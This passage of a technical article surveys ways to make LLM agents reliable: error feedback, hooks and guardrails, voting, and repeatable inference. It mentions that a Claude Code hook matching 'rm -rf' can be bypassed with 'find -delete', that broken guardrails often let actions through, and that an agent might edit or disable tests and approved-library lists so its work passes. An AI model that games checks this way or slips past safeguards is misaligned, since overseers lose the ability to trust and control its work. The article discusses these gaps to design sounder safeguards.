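Retries helped little without the alternatives. With the plain error, Qwen won eight games on its first plan and only six more on later plans, compared with nine and 27 more with the full record. Telling the model exactly which command had failed raised success little over the plain error. Adding the alternatives to the short JSON record raised it by 36 percentage points for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

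JSON barely changed the number of wins. It reduced the number of plans from 147 to 130 for Qwen and from 161 to 149 for Llama, but the added label may have contributed to the reduction.

Allowing more attempts didn't make up for a poor message. On 15 of the games, Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four plans to eight. With the plain error, Qwen still won four games and Llama still won two. With the full record, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from nine to 11. These runs used temperature zero, which makes a model more likely to repeat itself. But the gap also appeared when Qwen played 20 games three times at a temperature of 0.3. It won five or six games each time with the plain error and 14 to 16 with the full record.

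The alternatives nearly eliminated invalid commands but left other mistakes. With the plain error, 35 of Qwen's games and 41 of Llama's ended on an invalid command. With the prose message, only two of Qwen's and four of Llama's did, but another 13 of Qwen's and 17 of Llama's ended without a win.

### When a checker can list the alternatives

Text games suit this kind of feedback unusually well, because the game software can list every valid command at any moment. A business system can do the same when the options form a short, known list, such as the items in a customer's order. According to Pydantic's *Retries*, when a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, replies with a list of the tools that do.

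Most checks on code can't produce such a list. A failed test can report that a function returned 7 when the test expected 8, but many different edits might fix the function. The planning program that Cui and colleagues used reports problems such as an undeclared name, and where they occur, but it can't check whether the attack makes sense. The available methods for checking meaning return only true or false, or a score from 0 to 5, so Cui and colleagues left those checks out of their feedback loop.

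Ray and Goyal did not measure how often checkers outside games can list alternatives. They recommend that, where possible, a checker report the location of the error, the value it found and the value it expected, and otherwise report only the information it has. Their lists never exceeded 12 commands, so the results may not apply to a database with thousands of valid names.

Listing the valid options in an error message is more useful when the options change as the agent works. For example, "open chest" would have been a valid command if the chest had been closed. An engineer who knows the valid options before the agent starts can put them in a schema instead.

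A badly worded message can also cause an error. In a demonstration from Pydantic's documentation, a user asks "Who is John?" and the agent searches for "John". The tool rejects the search with the message "Provide the full name", and the agent then searches for "John Doe". The demonstration is scripted, and nothing in the conversation supplies the surname. A real model could pass this check by inventing a surname. A message telling it to ask the user for the surname would be safer.

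### Checks by code, by execution, by a model and by a person

In the shop, code can compare the refund with the item's price. Some problems appear only when software carries out the action, such as the payment service rejecting the refund because the customer's card has expired. Another model can check whether the agent's email promises something the shop hasn't agreed to. A staff member can decide questions that have no fixed rule, such as whether $10 is a fair offer for a scratch, but this is slow and expensive.

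In a pilot study, Afoud and Wu (*VReAct*, 2026) measured code checks and model checks separately. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, searched 20 paragraphs to answer questions that required four linked facts. Code checked, among other things, that the answer wasn't empty and was the right type, such as a person or organization for a "who" question. In one version of the agent, the same Llama model then judged whether the evidence supported the answer.

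The code checks rejected 24 outputs and the model checks rejected three. Afoud and Wu count a correction when the agent responds to a rejection with a different answer that the checks accept. By this measure, code checks produced eight of the nine corrections, and running them required no model calls. The comparison favours code checks because three versions of the agent had them, while only one had model checks, which ran only on outputs that had already passed the code checks.

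The model caught only one error, an answer consisting of the placeholder "[...]". Afoud and Wu found that three lines of code could detect it. They suggest running a model check while developing an agent and writing a code check for each error the model catches repeatedly, leaving the model to judge questions of meaning.

A second model check, of the agent's plans, was less useful. It rejected all five plans it reviewed, typically because the plan couldn't guarantee what a search would return. No plan can guarantee that, so revising the plans only used up attempts.

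Passing the check at every step doesn't guarantee a sound result either. One question was about an Italian navigator who explored the eastern coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found that Esparza came from Guadalajara, Mexico. In the next step it wrongly returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, and from there it reached James Cook. Each answer was of the right type and appeared in the paragraphs, so each passed. Afoud and Wu point out that the step that produced Cook needed a region as input but received a person. Code that compared the two types could have caught the mismatch.

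The versions without checks gave no answers in ten scored runs, all of which reached a limit of 12 steps. In ten more runs without that limit, they kept searching until the company hosting the model refused further requests. The simplest checked version answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Those ten runs covered five questions, each asked twice, and the second round reproduced the first exactly, so the result amounts to four of five questions answered correctly.

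The checked versions also didn't allow the same action twice in a row, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone might have prevented the endless searching. The pilot therefore can't show how much the checks improved accuracy. It does show that it helps when an agent can stop and give a reason, because whoever receives the case can tell a refusal from an answer.

### Checks before and after an action

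Some checks can run before an agent acts, but a team can test an edit to a program only after the agent has made it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports both kinds of check through hooks, which run automatically at set points in its work. A hook can be a script, a request to a web service, a call to another tool, a question to a model or a separate agent. A script can reject an action by returning exit code 2 to Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the effect of a rejection depends on when the hook runs.

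| When the hook runs | What a rejection does |
|---|---|
| Before a tool call | Blocks the call and gives Claude the reason |
| After a tool call | Shows Claude the error, but the tool has already run |
| When Claude is about to finish | Makes Claude continue working |

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tries to delete a folder with the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`. A hook script finds `rm -rf` in the command and blocks the call. Claude then receives the reason and can try something else. The script matches only that text, so it would allow `find /tmp/build -delete`, which also removes the folder. A team could also use a hook to run its test suite when Claude finishes and send Claude back to work whenever a test fails.

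Some errors are hard to define in advance but follow patterns that software can learn from earlier runs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, trained a neural network on records of agents' past actions. Before the agent acts, the network labels the proposed action as sound or as a likely error, such as a repeated action or one whose precondition the agent hasn't met. If the network labels it a likely error, the agent receives a warning and reconsiders.

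Sending a neural network's error warnings back to the agent improved the pass rate by 14.69% on average across four benchmarks and three models. The warnings identified the type of error without suggesting a correct action, so a list of alternatives isn't always necessary. The network's labels were right between 62% and 93% of the time, depending on the benchmark and model. When accuracy is near the low end of that range, engineers have good reason to use the labels as warnings rather than to block actions.

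### What a rejection does in each toolkit

A rejection doesn't always lead to a retry. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, developers can attach checks called guardrails to the user's request, the agent's final answer or a tool. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, if a check on the request or the final answer fails, the library raises an error and halts the run. The developer's code must then determine what happens next. A tool guardrail can also skip the call and send the model a message such as "Remove secrets before calling this tool", so that the model can respond to the problem.

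The library can hold a sensitive action until a person reviews it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel order 123. The library records the request without carrying it out and saves the state of the run. Someone can approve or reject the cancellation later, and the same run then continues from where it stopped.

Guardrails may also fail to stop an action because of when or where they run. By default, a check on the user's request runs alongside the agent to save time, so the agent may have used a tool before the check fails, unless the developer makes the agent wait. In a chain of agents, checks on the request apply only to the first agent and checks on the final answer only to the last, so neither covers a refund paid by an agent in the middle. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that carries out the action.

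By default, Pydantic AI retries once when a check fails, sending the model the reason for the failure followed by "Fix the errors and try again." It limits retries separately for tool calls and the final answer, and raises an error when the retries for either run out.

These limits don't cap the total number of failures in a run. Each tool has its own count, which resets to zero after a success, so a tool that alternates between failure and success can fail many times. If the model calls a different nonexistent tool each time, each name also gets its own count. An engineer who wants a firm limit for the whole run has to set one separately.

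The check itself may also break. If a Claude Code hook crashes, takes too long or has a mistyped file path, the action usually goes ahead. Exit code 1 doesn't block the action either, although Unix programs conventionally use it to report failure. In version 2.1.295 and later, developers can set many hooks to block the action if the hook fails. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation for a separate guardrails library, a guardrail that can't run also lets the output through by default. This default is reasonable for a check on code formatting but dangerous for one on payments, where a broken check would let every refund through.

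### Reading the loop as a control system

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a model correcting its own answers in control engineering terms. If the loop were a heating system, the model would be the boiler, the error detector the thermometer, and the correction prompt the controller's command to the boiler. The comparison helps identify several ways a retry loop can go wrong.

One problem is delay. Radiators stay hot after a thermostat turns the boiler off, so a room can become warmer than the thermostat's setting. An agent has a similar problem when a check comes long after the mistake. In Thompson's example, a made-up variable at step 2 causes an error at step 50, by which time much of the work may depend on that variable. Thompson recommends checking every output immediately. This doesn't suit all work, since a change that involves two files may fail its tests until the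 agent has edited both.

Control engineers call it overshoot when a correction goes too far, and oscillation when the output swings back and forth. Wu and colleagues apply the first term to a correction that damages a good answer and the second to a model that alternates between two answers. Their system scores each answer's apparent errors from 0 to 1. In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price, and the model gives the total discount as 35%. The score combines three signals:

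- Two of five sampled solutions disagreed with the majority, which contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- The model rated its confidence in one step at 35 out of 100, which contributes 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23.
- The model judged that one step didn't follow from the previous one, which contributes the full 0.25.

The total is 0.64. The system then told the model that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and the model gave the right answer, 32%.

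If a correction raises the score by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous answer. If the model returns to an answer from two rounds earlier, the system picks the version with the lowest score. It stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 or after three rounds.

Wu and colleagues tested this system on 440 reasoning tasks they had built. GPT-4 answered 58.4% correctly without correction and 79.8% with the system, compared with 73.6% for the best rival method. The system averaged 14.7 model calls per task, against 6.2 for that rival. Without the rule that restores earlier answers, accuracy fell to 77.1% and the overshoot rate rose from 8.2% to 15.6%. Wu and colleagues measure overshoot by their own error score, so these rates don't directly measure how many right answers became wrong.

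The analogy does not hold for measurement, because a thermometer is independent of the boiler, while here the same model writes the answer and produces the evidence about its errors. Unlike a temperature reading, a score of 0.64 also doesn't show how far the output is from its target or in which direction, so the system has to identify the type of error and where it occurred.

The stopping rule has a related weakness, because it depends on whether the score has stopped changing, not on whether it is low. As written, the rule ends the loop after a correction that lowers the score from 0.64 to 0.62, even though the score is still high, but triggers another round after one that lowers it from 0.64 to 0.10.

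Engineers can often prove that a heating system will settle because they can describe mathematically how a room responds to heat, but they have no comparable description of how a language model responds to an error message. Wu and colleagues accept this and offer control theory as a "design vocabulary", without proofs of stability.

Software is easier to control than a room in one respect. A harness can discard a bad draft and restore the previous one exactly, whereas an overheated room takes time to cool. This advantage ends once the agent takes an action that nobody can undo.

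## The case for asking several times and taking a vote

A retry loop needs a checker that can recognise a wrong output, and often nobody can write one. If a customer emails to ask for a refund on "the broken one", no simple rule can tell the shop's software whether this means the kettle or the toaster. But if the model usually reads such emails correctly, the shop can have it read this one several times and act on the most common reading, without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. This works because the occasional mistakes are random, and it wouldn't help if the model made the same mistake every time.

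Suppose each reading is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time with three readings, 94% with five, and 99.9% with 21. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the right answer can win without a majority, even when the model gives it only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. With ten wrong answers at 7% each, the right one leads by a wide margin.

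Researchers call this method self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% with one answer per problem to 74.4% with a vote over 40 answers. An agent has to vote on proposed actions before any of them takes effect. For example, the shop can ask for five readings of the email, but it should pay only one refund, after the vote.

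### A vote on every step

Long tasks need far better odds than these, because small error rates compound. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting could provide them. Their system, MAKER, splits a task into its smallest steps and gives each model call one step. It samples answers to that step until one answer leads every other by *k* votes, then moves on. It discards any response that is too long or badly formatted without counting it.

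Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The chance that the right answer wins is then

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

The reason is that every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the rival *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it also gives the overall odds of a right decision. At 99% accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote multiplies the odds by 99.

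| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of no error in a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four therefore costs about a third more and makes a task that would probably have failed almost certain to succeed. A task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

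The calculation assumes that votes are independent, that software can tell when two answers match, and that *p* is the same at every step and above one half. It also assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, so the odds would be better if the errors were scattered.

Small steps matter for voting because two long answers rarely match in full. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a task with 99% accuracy per step would cost over 10,000 times as much if each call handled 1,000 steps instead of one.

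### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tried MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the current arrangement, the previous move and a fixed procedure, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting arrangement.

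They first estimated several models' error rates on a sample of steps and projected the cost of the whole task. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors of the commercial models, but the cheaper gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars even after allowing for extra votes. They calculated that they needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of a perfect run. By the formula, that lead is enough only if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36% of steps. Three votes per step required more than 3.1 million responses in total.

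MAKER made every move correctly. It settled most steps in the first three rounds of voting, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially. Step 10,241 was an outlier that took 18 rounds. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some responses misidentified the bottom disk of a peg as its top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which the rules forbid. These responses gave two different resulting arrangements, which split their votes between two candidates. A line of code comparing the sizes of the two disks would have rejected both candidates.

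Discarding suspect responses helped mainly with steps like this. The software threw out responses longer than 750 tokens and those that broke the format, including any arrangement that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, against roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. But if errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the software accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, and discarding those responses reduced the number. Constrained decoding would hide part of this warning sign, because it would give a confused response a valid format.

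The procedure left the model little to decide. It was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left disk 1 in place. A short program can follow those rules without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, not whether they can devise one. In a smaller experiment, the model also had to propose ways to break up multiplication problems, and other calls voted on the proposals. With enough votes, this system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

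*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies small steps and voting to business work such as reconciling accounts and routing customers' requests. It reports that errors per action fell from 5% to 0.11% with five votes, and to 0.00034% when disputed actions received up to 13 votes. The last figure needs caution because it equals the manufacturing target the system is named after, 3.4 errors per million, and confirming a rate that low would take millions of checked actions. Extra votes produced a consensus in every disputed case, though the consensus could still be wrong.

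### Steps on which the wrong answer leads

Voting can fix the errors behind an average accuracy of 99% if every step fails 1% of the time, but not if one step in 100 fails every time. When a single wrong answer is more likely than the right one, collecting more votes makes failure more likely. For example, if the right answer to a step gets 40% of votes and a single rival gets 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%.

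In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a row. They gave the models a correct strategy and asked for one move per call, as in MAKER, and required the winning move to lead by three votes. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step, so voting worked. In Checkers Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. With 11 pieces a side, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 a side, where the solution is only 25 moves longer, voting raised it from zero to 16%.

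On its hardest steps, o4-mini usually chose the right move but miscounted a long run of red pieces when writing out the new row, leaving the row one piece short. Pushkin and Abbé's comparison included MAKER's voting but not its discarding, which they doubt would catch errors the model makes confidently. But MAKER checked that all 20 disks were present, and a similar count of the pieces would have rejected these rows. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on votes alone, but weaker evidence against combining votes with a simple code check.

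Their own remedy, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its one-move answers disagree. It starts some of these predictions from the previous position, so that the model reaches the hard step from an easier one, then takes a vote over all the predictions for the current move. With 12 pieces a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle 56% of the time with LEAD, but used over four times as many tokens as with ordinary voting. With 14 pieces a side, Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD, solving the puzzle 84% of the time, compared with every time with ordinary voting.

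### How often one model repeats its mistakes

A vote can pick a wrong answer even when the model has produced the right one many times. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time and the vote 45%, with little improvement after 64 samples, although at least one answer was right on 88% of the problems. Repeated runs of the same problem were almost perfectly independent statistically. This didn't help on the problems the vote got wrong, because every answer came from the same model and prompt, and the most likely answer was a wrong one.

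Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to be right on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers per question from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions, but its average still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% because the gains were larger on a smaller number of questions. Voting hurts when a wrong option is the most common answer. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always choose the wrong one.

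Voting helps stronger models less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 95% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. When they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answers wrong. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points.

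*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning itself makes errors more alike. It switched reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models, because comparisons between models would also reflect their many other differences. On a test with nine wrong options per question, two wrong answers from the larger model matched 59% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, they would match 11% of the time. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and both models.

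This didn't make voting less effective overall. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average, so fewer votes were at risk of picking a wrong answer. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers when the model seemed more confident. Across 280 combinations of method, test and model, none reliably beat a plain vote.

### Whether other models make different mistakes

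Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different steps of Checkers Jumping. A vote among several models might therefore get steps right that a single model would get wrong, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

Models share many more mistakes on questions of knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they were more likely to share errors if they were more accurate or were related. Some pairs with no publicly known connection also gave almost identical wrong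 answers.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the effect of such overlap. If the errors of *n* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the voters are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a panel of nine models, used to judge other models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the nine were equivalent to about two independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

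### Answers that don't match and plans that are wrong

Votes also need answers that software can compare. Moves in a puzzle either match exactly or don't, but Yagubyan found that agents' written replies rarely matched word for word even when their actions did. Tool calls are easier to compare, though equally good calls can still differ. In the banking task where a customer was owed $204, an exact comparison would count a single credit and two smaller ones as different answers, though both are right. Another model call could decide which answers are equivalent, but it could get this wrong. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when it is unclear which answers are equivalent, extra votes can produce "a confident shared error".

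Many agent tasks also come without a reliable list of steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 56 of them, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the system would have followed again if restarted from an earlier point. Voting on individual steps would not fix such a plan, since the most common answer at each step could be to follow it.

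In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A vote on any of those turns would probably have favoured waiting, because the agent's record indicated that it had asked Alex. A vote could have helped when the agent chose to rename the account, but only if most samples had proposed something better.

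## Repeatable inference, or a fixed check on what takes effect

Voting only helps if runs differ, and it doesn't remove the differences. Engineers can instead make the model always give the same output for the same input, or they can let runs differ and put a fixed check between the agent's work and anything it could change. Only whoever operates the model's servers can make its output repeatable, but engineers can add a fixed check to the harness around any model.

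### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Rounding can change a model's output even at temperature zero because a sum rounded at each step depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 3 and 3. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, then loses each 3 to rounding in the same way, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 and 6, and their sum of 1006 rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's scores come from very long sums, so the order of addition still changes their last digits.

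The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling, because servers process requests together in batches to save time. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with a sum of four numbers on a chip with two processors. If the batch contains one request, the software gives each processor two of the numbers, so that neither is idle, and then combines the results. If it contains four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would give 1010 when the server is quiet and 1000 when it is busy.

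*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the unpredictable order in which a chip's processors finish their work is not the main cause, although many people had blamed it. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same outputs, but no user controls what everyone else sends.

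To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, the model began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and as "New York City" in the other eight. Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was harmless.

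Rounding seldom changes a token, but one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside other requests. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and the next difference followed almost immediately. In an agent, the first different token may begin a different search command, as it did in the Django runs.

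### Servers that repeat their answers

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the new routines, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them.

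vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, now offer modes based on this method. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature, but lists dozens of models on which it has passed tests. An early version was less dependable: Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, found that it failed with every small model they tried on their machines.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode was on average 34% slower in two of the three versions it timed. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

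The mode also works above temperature zero. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, developers can set a seed, a number that determines all the random draws, so the same seed always gives the same response. An engineer taking a vote must give each sample a different seed, because samples with the same seed would be identical.

These modes slow every request on the server. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second while handling 11 requests. When one request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang ran all 11 through the slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

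The LLM-42 system generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, which keeps the order of the additions the same. If the two versions differ, the system keeps the text before the first difference, adds the recomputed token, and discards the rest. It does this only when a user requests repeatability, so the same server still produced 911 tokens per second.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the ordinary fast routines and makes every batch the same size. If it has room for 256 requests and only 200 are active, it fills the other places with dummy tokens. It also reads each new prompt separately, so other prompts can't affect the arithmetic. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more text than vLLM's deterministic mode, which had cut output by up to 74%. Zhao and colleagues checked repeatability on only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. But they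 also compared the exact probabilities of those tokens, which would have revealed rounding differences too small to change the text.

Which system is faster depends on the traffic. CoRun wastes most of its work when few requests are active. With a single request, it was slower than vLLM's mode once it padded the batch beyond 64 places. LLM-42 suits servers on which few requests need repeatability. When every request needed it, LLM-42 was slower than both CoRun and vLLM's mode in Zhao and colleagues' tests. With one Qwen model, it discarded 45% of the tokens it had generated.

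CoRun guarantees identical output only while the model, settings, hardware, software and number of chips sharing the model stay the same. Upgrading the server may therefore change the answers, even though each new answer is repeatable.

### What hosted models promise

Most companies that use leading models reach them through the model developer's interface, where they can't choose how the servers do arithmetic. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a seed setting that makes "a best effort to sample deterministically", without a guarantee, and a fingerprint that shows when OpenAI has changed its servers. OpenAI has marked both features as deprecated. A developer who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum couldn't find a seed setting in the company's newer interface.

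Anthropic warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero, which its recent models don't accept. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, warns that even with a seed, responses generally become less repeatable when developers allow longer outputs. This fits Gond and colleagues' finding, since rounding has more chances to change a token in a longer answer. An engineer who builds an agent on these interfaces can't count on two runs being identical.

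### A repeatable run can still be wrong

Making output repeatable doesn't make it more accurate. In the partnership task, Gemini 4 Argon paid the same wrong amount in all eight runs, even though the servers weren't deterministic. Repeatable inference would have made both Django runs take the same course, but nothing in the method favours the one that passed. If both had followed the failing run, starting again from the same prompt would have repeated the failure.

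The guarantee also covers only identical inputs. If one customer writes "my kettle arrived cracked" and another writes "the kettle has a crack in it", the different wording changes the model's scores regardless of rounding, so the agent might refund one customer and ask the other for a photograph. Each email would get the same response every time, but the shop would still treat two customers with the same problem differently. A new date in the prompt or a new search result also changes the input.

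Repeatability is most useful for finding faults. An engineer can reproduce a failed run exactly, change one part of the harness, and know that any difference comes from that change and not from server load. The engineer still needs to test the change on other tasks, because a small change to a prompt may happen to fix one run and break another.

### A fixed check around a variable run

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that asking whether two runs produce identical outputs is the wrong place to start. They ask which differences affect later steps. Their design, the Deterministic Envelope, works as follows:

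1. The agent starts from an accepted state, such as an approved version of a program. Before the run, engineers fix the properties that matter and the conditions for accepting a result. They also record the prompt, model version, settings and permissions.
2. The agent works freely. It can call the model and its tools in any order, and everything it produces is a draft.
3. A check compares the draft with the conditions.
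4. If the draft passes, it becomes the new accepted state, and the next stage starts from there. If it fails, the accepted state doesn't change.

Thompson's retry loop checks every output immediately, whereas Mandl and colleagues allow many unchecked model calls in a row, as long as nothing outside the draft depends on them yet.

Two results are equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. If π(*y*) stands for the values of those properties in a result *y*, then *y* and *y*′ are equivalent when π(*y*) = π(*y*′). In the banking task where a customer was owed $204, one credit of $204 is equivalent to separate credits of $121 and $83 if later steps use only the balance. They are not equivalent if a later step charges a fee for each transaction.

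Mandl and colleagues propose this design but report no experiment. Researchers have measured how some individual limits in a harness affect repeatability, but Mandl and colleagues know of no measurements that show where to put the boundary between free work and a check.

### Three runs of one change

Mandl and colleagues work through an example in which a coding agent adds a check for bank account numbers to a payment system. The written requirement is that the system must reject an invalid international account number, or IBAN, with error code 422. A result has to meet seven conditions:

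- Tests confirm that the system rejects invalid numbers with code 422.
- All the existing tests still pass.
- The change adds no software library from outside an approved list.
- The system's public interface stays the same.
- A code scan finds no new problem of medium or higher severity.
- The agent has changed files only in the payments folder.
- The acceptance tests for this requirement are unchanged.

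In the first run, the agent writes the check itself and meets all seven conditions, so its code becomes the accepted version. In another run, it uses an outside library that isn't on the approved list, so the harness rejects the code, even though it may work perfectly. In a third run, the agent organises its code differently from the first but again meets all seven conditions. The two results are equivalent in the relevant properties, so the harness could accept either.

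However, the conditions don't mention lowercase letters. One run could produce code that accepts an account number typed in lowercase, another could produce code that rejects it, and both would pass. A customer's payment could then succeed or fail depending on which run's code the team had accepted. Repeatable inference would make the agent choose the same behaviour each time, but that behaviour might be wrong. Mandl and colleagues propose clarifying the requirement and adding a test for future changes, but someone must first notice the gap. They offer no general method for finding the properties that matter.

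Some of the design's seven conditions may require no new work. A company that handles payments may already run the existing tests, scan its code and restrict new libraries, so the engineer would mainly have to write the tests for account numbers.

The agent must not be able to edit those tests, because it might delete a failing test or change the expected error code to match its own mistake. Mandl and colleagues also protect the list of approved libraries and the configuration that runs the tests. Otherwise, the agent in the rejected run could have added its library to the list, and an agent with faulty code could have switched the tests off. The agent may still write additional tests, but the check relies on tests that the agent can't change.

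### Actions that nobody can reverse

In the coding example, the agent works on a separate copy of the program, so a rejected draft does no damage and the harness can wait until the end to check it. If the agent can send emails or pay refunds as it works, a check at the end may come too late.

Mandl and colleagues therefore place the boundary before the point where a variation could have an irreversible effect, however many model calls come before it. In the shop, the agent could read the email, look up the order and revise its decision several times without any check. The harness would then check the refund immediately before paying it and hold the confirmation email until the payment had gone through.

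How strict the check should be also depends on how easily somebody can judge the result.

| Effect of the action | Result is easy to check | Result is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Let the agent do a lot of work, then accept the result automatically | Accept the result, then review it or a sample of results later |
| Irreversible | Keep the stretch of free work short and check strictly before the action | Have a person approve it, or don't use a model for this step |

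A full refund for the kettle belongs in the bottom left, because code can compare the amount with the price. An offer of $10 for a scratch belongs in the bottom right, since no rule determines whether it is fair.

Coding agents already enforce limits at different points. According to Mandl and colleagues, Claude Code checks individual actions, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code and can't approve or merge its own changes. A second model sometimes approves Claude Code's actions, so the check itself can vary from run to run. Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check is reliable enough.

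Some systems that can't reverse an action try to compensate for it. A travel agent can cancel a wrong flight and book another, though the airline may charge a fee. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes how such a booking could go wrong even if every program works correctly. An agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing the reservation. During that time the customer changes the date to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th.

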